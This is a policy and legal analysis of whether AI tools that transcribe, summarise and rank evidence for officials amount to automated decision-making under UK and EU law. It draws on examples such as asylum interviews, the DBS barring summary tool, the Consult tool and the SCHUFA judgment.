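# Safeguards for AI Tools That Summarise Information for Human Decision-Makers

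## What tools that transcribe, summarise and rank do

Public bodies and employers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare the material that people use to make decisions. A social worker may assess a family using notes that software wrote from a recording of a visit, and a caseworker may open a file that has a machine-written summary placed before the evidence. In both cases the person, not the software, makes the decision and is accountable for it.

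A transcription tool turns speech into a written record, often with an AI-written note added. A summarisation tool shortens source material (the original interview, file, evidence or recording) for a person to read before deciding. A ranking tool orders cases, people or documents, which affects which ones a person looks at first, or at all. Many products combine these functions. Parker (2025) suggests in *Transcribing trust* that "transcription" may increasingly be a misnomer, because many of the tools also summarise, write reports or support decisions. She wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI.

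Lawyers disagree about how the law should treat tools that transcribe, summarise and rank information for human decision-makers. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people specific protections against automated decision-making (ADM), meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on automated processing. If a person signs the decision, it is unclear whether it still counts as based "solely" on automated processing. The answer depends partly on what the tool does to the material before that person reads it.

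### One interview, three functions

Suppose an official must assess an application based on an interview that runs to 50 pages when transcribed. On page 6, the applicant describes an attack and dates it to 2015. On page 41, she gives the year as 2023. On page 42, she explains that the first date followed the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven to eight years behind the Western one. She is silent for almost a minute before she names the attacker.

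A transcription tool records nearly all of the words. The transcript includes both years and the explanation. It probably leaves out the silence, her tone of voice, her facial expressions and her gestures, unless the format has a place for them. Parker asks whether note-taking will come to cover only spoken information. An official with time to search the full 50 pages can still find everything the applicant said.

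A summarisation tool might reduce those pages to one. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, defines summarising as producing "a shorter version of a piece of content that describes the important elements". Which elements are important depends on the reader. The two years matter to an official testing whether the account is consistent, whereas a doctor would want to know about the injuries. A summary for the official could well include the sentence "The applicant gave different years for the attack (2015 and 2023)" and omit page 42. That sentence is accurate, but it leaves the official with a doubt that the full interview resolves.

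Ranking tools put documents in order without shortening them. If 200 such interviews are waiting, a tool might sort the transcripts by apparent complexity, and the official would start at the top. The official usually doesn't know why each transcript was placed where it was, and in practice doesn't read the ones they haven't reached by the end of the working day.

The same thing happens when someone searches a single file. The Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026) describes a new search function, in use since October 2025, for a case system in which probation staff record more than 40 million contact logs a year. The old function matched exact words, so a search for "smoking" could miss a note about "cigarettes", and staff ran several searches to be safe. The new one also recognises related meanings and misspellings.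 Without a ranking tool, people often have to rely on a worse search, and they seldom read everything.

### Selecting passages and writing new ones

A summary can be extractive, made of passages copied from the source material, or generative (researchers also say "abstractive"), made of new sentences. Most of the tools that have spread since 2023 produce generative summaries.

For the interview, an extractive tool might place the sentence from page 6 next to the one from page 41. The official could find both word for word in the transcript, but the summary could still leave out page 42. A generative tool can combine all three passages: "She dates the attack to 2023, which is 2015 in the Ethiopian calendar." This is shorter and better than any summary made by copying. But because the tool writes its own sentences, it can also produce one with no basis in the transcript, which is called a hallucination.

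*AI in Asylum Decisions*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, objects that the Home Office's asylum tools can filter or omit relevant facts because they generate text instead of retrieving it. Omission is a real risk, but any summary leaves things out, even one made only of retrieved text. Generating the text adds the risk that facts will be altered or invented.

Generative tools mostly rely on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The summarisation tool puts a prompt (for example, "Summarise this interview in at most 500 words under the following headings") before the transcript and splits this input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the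 most likely, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a summary.

This basic procedure does not list the facts in the interview and check the summary against them. Developers have to add that check as a separate step. Because the procedure usually chooses tokens partly at random, two runs on the same transcript can produce different summaries.

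What the summary keeps depends on several things besides the interview, including the prompt. If the prompt specifies a heading for inconsistencies but none for explanations, the summary has an obvious place for the two conflicting years but not for the calendar that explains them. Someone writes the prompt once and it applies to every case, so a view of what is relevant enters every file, possibly without the official ever seeing it.

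A summary's length also affects what it leaves out. At 300 words a page, the interview runs to 15,000 words, so a 500-word summary is one-thirtieth as long. A summary three times that length would be much more likely to mention the calendar. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. Current models can easily take 50 pages, but case files can run to thousands, and developers then have to split them. Consult, a UK government tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations, splits long input in this way. According to the transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, the software inserts the responses into a prompt template and divides them into batches when they do not fit into one prompt.

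Splitting a text makes its order important. If pages 1 to 25 go into one batch and pages 26 to 50 into another, the model processes the 2015 date without the later explanation. A final step that merges the two partial summaries uses only those summaries, which may omit the calendar. Order can also matter when the whole text fits, because language models have tended to make better use of the beginning and end of a long input than of its middle, although this varies a good deal between models. Each new token also depends on those already written, so a summary that opens with "inconsistent" is more likely to go on to emphasise inconsistencies.

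### Flags, cut-offs and drafts

These tools differ from systems that score people or issue decisions about them. A plain summary of an interview reports what the applicant said and leaves the evaluation to the official. A scoring system takes data about the applicant and returns a number, such as an estimated probability that her account is false. Data protection law calls the automated evaluation of a person's reliability, health or work performance "profiling". A system that issues decisions also sends the applicant the outcome, such as a refusal.

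In practice, however, the distinction between summarising and scoring is easy to lose. If a tool adds the line "Credibility: low" to the top of the one-page summary, it gives the official a score in words, even though the rest of the page is unchanged. Some transcription products already add recommendations to the record, according to the project page of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*.

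A cut-off turns a ranked list into a filter. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, a ranking tool sorts them, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. The other 360 applicants are rejected because of their rank, without anyone reading their applications. Without a formal cut-off, the list only sets the order of reading, but the result is the same if the recruiter stops after 40.

Some tools also draft decisions. When a tool writes a refusal letter, the official can change any or all of it, but she starts from an outcome the tool has proposed. This can happen even if nobody meant to build a decision tool. Many social-care products fill in standard templates, and if a template has a box for the recommended outcome, the software that completes it has drafted a decision.

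### Tools in use

Social work and medicine have taken up transcription fastest. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, report that dozens of English local authorities are piloting tools that record, transcribe and summarise assessment meetings into standardised templates. CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group that draws on the Ada Lovelace Institute's research, puts the figure for social care at 85 local authorities. It adds that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through the healthcare platform Accurx, though not all of them necessarily use it. Parker reports that NHS England warned in 2025 that many tools in widespread clinical use did not comply with its rules on data protection and clinical safety, and told providers to stop using those tools.

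Even users' accounts of how much these tools do are not quite consistent. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, described the product Magic Notes at a February 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. In the transcript, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, he compares it to a Dictaphone and a typist, and says that his staff do not ask it to analyse anything. But he also says that after an hour's supervision meeting the tool "comes out with actions", and a typist does not normally work out what a meeting agreed. Staff in the pilot reported saving up to nine hours a week, and every worker must edit the note before it enters the case system. At the same event, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke of records that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed an account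 of parents whose arguments were distressing a child. Somebody may well have talked about the pets, but those were the wrong details to select.

In July 2026 the UK government accepted proposals that would allow police officers to use software to identify and sort files they now review by hand, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Officers must currently summarise every file that could be relevant to an investigation, and an average fraud case contains over 4 million documents. A pilot will also test machine-written summaries, and the aim is to extend them to all forces in 2027.

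To select themes, the consultation tool Consult first classes each free-text answer as for or against the proposal, batches the answers accordingly, and has a language model list the topics in each batch. It then merges these lists into a much shorter one. According to a UK government evaluation, the policy team then reviews the themes, adding, editing or removing some, and Consult assigns all the responses to the themes that remain. In its first live use, on a 2025 Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers left the assigned themes unchanged for 60% of responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Their corrections hardly altered the overall ranking of themes. By October 2025, Consult had grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours, according to *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves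 Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025).

When the department announced the Scottish results, it said that officials would soon no longer read every response to major consultations, though they would still review the themes and the sorting (DSIT, *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*). This may be tolerable when the aim is to count opinions, since errors in single responses can largely cancel out. But a point that only one respondent makes will presumably not become a theme, however good it is.

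Errors in a summary of one person's file do not cancel out. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and it says these decisions are often "very difficult and finely balanced". In mid-October 2026 it published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. When a caseworker first opens a referral that came through the online portal, the tool attaches a summary of the evidence to the case, citing the source document for each point. About 16 caseworkers use it at triage, the first look at a case, for some 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each. The DBS had first tested the tool on fabricated data, on 15 redacted training cases of at most 60 pages, and on roughly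 140 real cases. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure.

The tool runs on three models. One writes captions for images, much as a transcription tool turns speech into text. Another searches the file, ranking its passages and keeping only those above a cut-off. The third, a language model, then writes the summary from those passages. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from the retrieved passages. Illingworth points out that none of them tests whether the search retrieved the right passages, so a summary could miss a page, pass every check, and still carry citations that work. He infers this from the design and reports no case in which it happened, but the inference looks sound.

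The DBS says caseworkers must still review the source material and make all decisions, and according to the record, the tool "does not replace human judgement, review or decisions". This review will catch the missing page if the caseworker reads the whole file. A caseworker who closes the case after reading the summary and following a few citations will miss it, and the person referred may go on working with children.

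People who know the field describe this work in very different terms. In May 2026 techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry, counted case-record summarisation and meeting transcription among "low-risk, supportive tasks". *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, a study in which Joung, Nam and colleagues tried out an AI note-taker with four social workers in South Korea, starts from the fact that such records determine who is eligible for help and whose needs the welfare system recognises. Both descriptions fit the DBS caseworker's work. She closes the referral under her own name, but she relies on what the search happened to retrieve, which leaves open whether she or the tool has made the decision.

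## The view that a summary is an aid and the human still decides

One answer is that the caseworker made the decision. She could open any page of the referral, disagree with the summary, ask for more evidence, and close the case or take it further. The software could do none of these things. Its summary was much like a colleague's covering note, and writing one does not normally make the colleague the decision-maker.

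People who take this view begin with the danger that the ADM rules address, a decision about someone's life that no person has considered. In one recent example, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and drivers whose ratings stayed low permanently lost their accounts and the income from them. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Uber has stopped the practice and is appealing against the fine.

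The authority found that the software shut a driver out before he could make his case to a person. The asylum applicant whose summary omits page 42 can still persuade the official, who has the whole interview, can find the mention of the Ethiopian calendar in it, and can grant the claim. The main remedy in the ADM rules is to have a person look at the case, and this applicant has had that from the start.

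UK government policy is based on the same idea. Under the government's voluntary AI Playbook (2025), services that affect someone's legal status or rights may use AI only to support decisions that a human makes (quoted in *Humans in the lead*, which the law firm Shoosmiths wrote for London Councils in 2026).

The main objection to this argument is that it assumes the official considers the case. If she reads one page and signs, she can disagree with the summary but has no reason to, because the information that would give her one is in pages she hasn't read. Both EU and UK law address this problem to some extent, since they cover what the person did as well as whether a person was involved.

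### From "solely" to "meaningful"

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive applied this restriction more broadly in 1995, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has contained it since 2018.

Article 22 applies to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

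The word "solely" supports the view that the human decides, because the legislators could have written "mainly" or "partly". When an official weighs a summary together with the file, the country evidence and her own impression of the applicant, it would be odd to say that the decision rests solely on the software.

In their 2017 guidelines, however, the EU's data protection authorities rejected the most literal reading, that any human involvement is enough. They said the involvement should be more than a token gesture and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 still applies if an official approves every output without reading it.

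A well-run office can meet that standard. Shoosmiths lists the controls that counted in an organisation's favour in a recent Austrian case. The organisation trained its advisers to make independent assessments, had people routinely scrutinise the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned, who also had a right to independent review. An asylum or benefits office could do all of this and still use summaries. The SCHUFA case is harder to reconcile with this view. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

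Article 22 may also change. The data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading. Its November 2025 proposal would rewrite the article as a list of permitted cases, but it kept the words "based solely on automated processing", so it would not resolve the dispute about summaries.

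The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The police and other law enforcement bodies must apply the same test under the provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act, though only adverse effects count there.

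Article 22B restricts ADM that relies even partly on special category data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. The safeguards for all ADM, listed in Article 22C, are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so they could settle the status of AI summaries without a new Act.

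Under the old Article 22, organisations had an incentive to involve a person in the process, because this took them outside a general prohibition. For ordinary data, that incentive has now largely gone. Shoosmiths expects that organisations will be able to fully automate more decisions, as long as they provide the safeguards.

Interviews about asylum and disability benefits are different because they are full of special category data. Asylum applicants talk about their religion, politics, ethnicity or sexuality, and benefit claimants talk about their health. If an official refuses either kind of claim without being meaningfully involved in the decision, the refusal is unlawful unless the department can satisfy Article 22B. The department may therefore have to prove that a human still decides, and this matters most in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

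### What the regulator's draft implies for interviews

Support for this view comes from draft guidance on these articles, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published on 31 March 2026. In one chapter, *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO considers an organisation that uses generative AI to summarise a meeting. It concludes that this is "unlikely to lead to a legal, or similarly significant effect, in most cases", and so falls outside the ADM rules.

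The ICO's conclusion depends on the effect of the summary. The ICO does not argue that a summary can never be a decision, or that the person who reads it supplies the human involvement. Most meetings do not determine anyone's legal rights, so minutes of a budget meeting stay outside the rules even if no one checks them. That reason does not apply to a summary of an asylum interview, which takes place so that the state can decide whether to protect the applicant.

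The draft sets three conditions for ADM: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives "decision" a broad meaning, covering "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. The system must evaluate or analyse personal information in some way. Merely applying a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not enough.

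Under this definition, some summaries contain decisions. If a summary includes the sentence "The applicant gave different years for the attack", the software has reached a conclusion by analysing personal information, and that conclusion may well influence what the official does. A bare transcript contains no such conclusion, and a summary that lists the applicant's statements under neutral headings falls somewhere between the two.

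The ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement are demanding. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The organisation should apply these criteria every time it makes a decision about someone, and record how the human took part. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because if a department compares only one summary in 20 with the interview, the other 19 decisions have had no human involvement.

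In one example, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, although software collected all the data. Supporters of the view can fairly say that an official who reads a summary is in much the same position as the HR manager.

The comparison is good but incomplete. The manager can look at the whole record of arrivals, which might be ten lines long, whereas the official has a one-page summary of 50 pages.

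Suppose she refuses the claim because of the two dates. If the refusal is the decision, it plainly has a legal effect, and what matters is whether she took the relevant data into account. She did if she read the passages on the dates and weighed the explanation. If she read only the summary, it is hard to see how she took page 42 into account.

If someone instead treats the finding of inconsistency as the decision, human involvement would require a person to test that finding against the interview before relying on it. A defender of the view that the summary is only an aid would answer that the finding is not itself a refusal and so has no significant effect of its own. The ICO advises organisations to consider all three conditions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point.

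Treating the refusal as the decision fits the statute better, since the refusal changes the applicant's legal position. This supports the view that the human still decides when an official reads the summary critically and goes back to the interview where it matters. It doesn't protect a department whose officials sign what the summary suggests, and a signature doesn't show which of these an official did.

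This view is harder to defend for ranking tools than for summaries. In another of the ICO's examples, a hospital's system triages patients by predicting how urgent their conditions are. This is ADM if no human is meaningfully involved, even though the system refuses nobody treatment, presumably because a patient's place in the queue can matter as much as the treatment. A tool that sets the order of asylum interviews might delay somebody by months before any official reads their claim, and the official who decides the claim cannot undo that delay.

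All of this remains provisional. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 and included a question on whether respondents agreed with the definition of "decision", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on automated decision-making, including profiling*. Mondaq's legal commentary *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicted final guidance in the summer, but the ICO's own schedule gave "Winter 2026". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, and its report *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Until the final version appears, the previous guidance remains available, though it predates the new articles.

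A statutory code on AI and automated decision-making is also due, probably not before 2027. It will carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. A worked example about case summaries in either document would help officials more than the example about meetings.

### Preparatory tasks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to adopting the view in so many words. The Act regulates AI systems as products and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses in its Annex III includes examining asylum applications, assessing eligibility for public benefits and selecting job applicants. Article 6(3) then exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".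 The exemption is open to a system that does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
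- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that falls within one of the listed uses.

The fourth exemption, for preparatory tasks, matters most for summaries. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, give indexing, searching, processing text and speech, and translating initial documents as examples. Transcription and file search fit these examples easily. A company that sells a summarisation tool can argue that summarising is text processing and that the official's assessment begins only when the tool has finished.

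However, the recital justifies the exemption on the ground that a preparatory output can have only a very low impact on the assessment that follows. A document index meets that standard because it directs the official to the documents, but a summary that she reads instead of the interview may have a very large impact. The asylum entry in Annex III also covers systems that assist authorities in examining applications, including assessing the reliability of evidence. If every tool that assists an official counted as preparatory, that entry would cover almost no systems.

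The exemptions do not cover a system on the list that profiles people, which is always high-risk even if its task is narrow or preparatory. Profiling includes evaluating a person's reliability, so one line in a summarisation tool's prompt could decide how the law classes it. A tool that writes "Credibility: low" would almost certainly lose its exemption, while one that only reports what the applicant said would probably keep it. A heading for inconsistencies is a less clear case, because the software has to compare the applicant's statements with one another to fill it in, and the usual reason for comparing them is to judge whether she is reliable.

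The company that provides the system makes this assessment itself and must document it before putting the system on the market. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish guidelines, originally due by February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a company will struggle to defend a reading of "preparatory" that contradicts them.

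The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 when Shoosmiths wrote in January that year. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Shoosmiths thinks the Act is unlikely to affect UK councils directly but expects it to shape the products they can buy.

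### Long files and tired readers

The practical argument may persuade more officials than the legal one. Many files never get a careful reading from start to finish, though critics often compare summaries with one. Suppose an official has four 50-page interviews to read and needs two minutes for each page. Reading them takes six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves her almost no time that day to check country evidence or write a decision. By the fourth interview she is probably skimming, and she might miss what is on page 42 even though she isn't using a summary.

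No investigator can read all 4 million documents in an average fraud case, so the practical choice is between methods of selecting from them. Delay can also harm people, such as an applicant who waits a year for a decision because officials insist on reading every page.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a summarisation tool applies one prompt to every file, so a flaw in the prompt can affect thousands of people in the same way, whereas tired officials miss different things in different files. Second, the time a summary saves goes into closer reading only if managers allow it. If they raise the daily target from four interviews to eight, the official is as rushed as before and has read less of each case.

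Classifying every summary as ADM would also create a lot of work. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation must give each person information about the particular decision, including how it reached the outcome and which aspects of the case influenced it. It must also respond within a month to anyone who challenges the decision, though it can extend this deadline for complex requests. If each summary from the DBS tool counted as ADM, its small team of caseworkers would have to provide some 1,200 explanations a month for documents that don't decide anything on their own. Anyone who asked for human intervention would get a person to review the summary, which is already the caseworker's job.

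The cost argument is a strong one against a rule covering every office tool, but a rule need not be that broad. The ADM rules cover only decisions with a significant effect, so they already exclude meeting notes, diary software and most email. A narrower rule for summaries of evidence in asylum, benefits and barring cases would cost much less, and we cannot tell from the cost argument whether it would be worthwhile.

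Some of the evidence that regulation discourages AI adoption is about unclear rules more than strict ones. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as one of the top barriers to adopting AI. In another survey it cites, 37% of business leaders had no plans to use AI, largely because they found the regulation unclear. Both surveys rely on businesses' own accounts of their reluctance, and public bodies may behave differently. Even at face value, the figures support making rules clearer at least as much as making them lighter.

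Supporters can also point to what organisations do in practice. The same assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. Shoosmiths notes that in 2023 the ICO looked at how councils used algorithms for benefits and housing and found no cause for concern, largely because it detected no decisions without human involvement. The ICO's review predates most of the generative tools now in use.

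A more basic problem with the survey answers is that organisations have a reason to describe their tools as aids. The ICO observes that many of them classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. But Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that when the ICO examined recruitment, many employers used the same label for tools that in practice often worked without meaningful human involvement.

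## The view that preparing the information is part of the decision

The employers the ICO examined could usually identify a manager who had clicked "reject", just as an asylum official can point to her own signature. Critics reply that the software may already have determined the outcome. If the summary omits page 42, where the applicant explains why they gave two dates, the official can weigh what she sees fairly and still refuse a claim she would have granted after reading the full interview.

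On this view, a protection that depends on who takes the final step is too easy to avoid, because an organisation can add a person at the end. An official who approves everything unread fails the test of meaningful involvement, but the test is harder to apply to one who thinks carefully about information that software selected. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview written before the SCHUFA judgment, much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgement and so appears to escape Article 22.

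In 1992, while the 1995 directive was still a draft, the European Commission warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". It feared that officials would give such results too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) quotes this passage as evidence that the rule was meant to cover people who defer to machines as well as machines that act alone.

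Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised the riskier groups more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports the Home Office's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Applicants of certain nationalities were still more likely to be refused, and they waited longer. This alone doesn't prove that the tool caused the difference, but officials who look harder at one group will tend to find more reasons to refuse it. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the hearing, so no court ruled on its defence.

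### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong.

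SCHUFA told OQ her score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions, the same defence the Home Office had used for its visa tool.

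Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, was the CJEU's first ruling on Article 22.

The CJEU concluded that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The lender might owe OQ an explanation but could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

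The gap supported a conclusion that the Court had already drawn from the three conditions in the article:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly, partly because a recital of the GDPR says that a decision "may include a measure", and held that it can cover a calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the Court treated this condition as met.
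- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases".

The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

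The Court relied on what usually happened to people with low scores, and did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank had considered OQ's application. This is the best legal support for the view that preparation is part of the decision, because an organisation cannot escape such a test by having a person sign the decision. UK courts may take the judgment into account, but it does not bind them, since it came after Brexit.

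### From a score to a summary

The reasoning is harder to apply to a summary of an asylum interview, which contains no probability and makes no recommendation. The broad meaning of "decision" only partly helps. Davis and Schwemer start from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's account, in which deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards them. A sentence about conflicting dates fits this account better than a neutral list of the applicant's statements does, as was also true of the ICO's draft definition.

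The requirement that the processing be automated is a smaller obstacle. A language model writes the summary without human help, and Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that other processing can count too. But the Court simplified its reasoning by relying on the fact that credit scoring is profiling, which a lawyer arguing that the article covers a neutral summary could not do.

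The effect is the hardest part to prove. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with scores below its threshold and refuses 970 of them. That pattern is strong evidence of the score's effect, whatever the staff say about their discretion. Now suppose 1,000 asylum summaries mention an inconsistency and officials refuse 700 of those claims. Many officials might have found the same inconsistency in the interview and refused anyway, so the figure doesn't show how strongly they drew on the summary. To find out, the department would have to compare decisions on the same files with and without the summary.

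The gap in protection is also narrower. The asylum authority holds both the interview and the summary and makes the decision itself, so it can give its reasons and the applicant can check them against what she said, whereas OQ had nothing comparable to check. But an applicant may read in her refusal letter that her dates conflict without learning that the official relied on a summary that omitted her explanation. Even if she finds out, the department probably cannot tell her why the model left out page 42.

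A summary headed "Credibility: low" would probably fall under the SCHUFA ruling if officials nearly always refused claims with that heading. A plain narrative summary probably falls outside the current holding. Lawyers could reasonably argue for extending the holding to such summaries based on the Court's warning about preparatory acts, although the Court tied that warning to cases with three parties.

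Other rulings give this view some support but do not settle the matter. A Dutch court had earlier examined SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud that produced reports on people who might deserve investigation. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found such a report had a significant effect on the person, though no legal effect. The court declined to say whether the report was an automated decision, but it took the effect into account when assessing whether the system violated the right to private life. In 2023, according to Davis and Schwemer, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to automated processing that preceded the dismissal of Uber and Ola drivers.

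In February 2025 the CJEU decided another credit-scoring case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and held that people subject to automated decision-making are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The ruling strengthens the protection for people who already have it, but does not extend it to reading aids such as summaries.

### Decisions made in stages

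Legal scholars had been working on the same problem before SCHUFA. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale wrote about "multi-stage profiling", in which software evaluates or sorts people at one stage and a person, or more software, acts on the result at another. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) identifies five complications for Article 22:

- People may be properly involved in most cases while the software alone settles the outcome for some.
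- The law does not specify which step in the chain is the decision.
- It is unclear whether a step is significant because of what it could do to people or only because of what it did to someone.
- An early automated step can rule out an outcome, however well a person does her job later.
- Attention to the final step can distract courts and regulators from earlier ones that matter as much.

Each of these can arise in an asylum office. Officials might read the whole interview if the summary looks complicated, but only the summary if it looks simple. The department could then truthfully report that its officials often read full interviews, even though they never did so for applicants whose summaries looked simple. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell, thinks the law's focus on the final decision is perhaps the most significant problem, because earlier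 steps shape the choices available to whoever makes that decision.

Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. SCHUFA partly supports their doubt. Palmiotto calls it a clear-cut case because the evidence showed that the bank had little discretion left, but expects the idea of a "determining role" to be harder to apply elsewhere.

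Her own answer is to ask what a tool's output does. Using Derya Ozkul's survey of technology in European migration and asylum systems, she distinguishes three functions besides fully automated decisions.

Automated triage sorts cases and assigns them to staff. The UK Home Office used it to assign more complex cases to more senior officers in the EU Settlement Scheme, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023. Automated suspicion flags people for investigation. Another Home Office tool sorted engaged couples into red and green groups to detect sham marriages. Couples it rated high-risk could face interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days.

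Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. In Canada, a tribunal withdrew refugee status from two sisters after concluding that they were Kenyan, not Somali. The main evidence was a photo comparison made with facial recognition software. People made the decision, but they might well have decided differently without the software's match. The Federal Court later found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

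Palmiotto thinks all three functions usually fall outside Article 22 because officials keep some discretion. She argues that they can still violate people's rights, and that each function threatens different rights. For example, triage can discriminate, and unreliable evidence can make a procedure unfair.

A summary does not fit neatly into these categories. Unlike a facial recognition match, it is not supposed to add a new fact. But if an official cites the summary's phrase "different years for the attack" as a reason to disbelieve the applicant, that phrase is being used as evidence against her. Evidence is therefore the closest category, at least for summaries that compare statements or comment on them.

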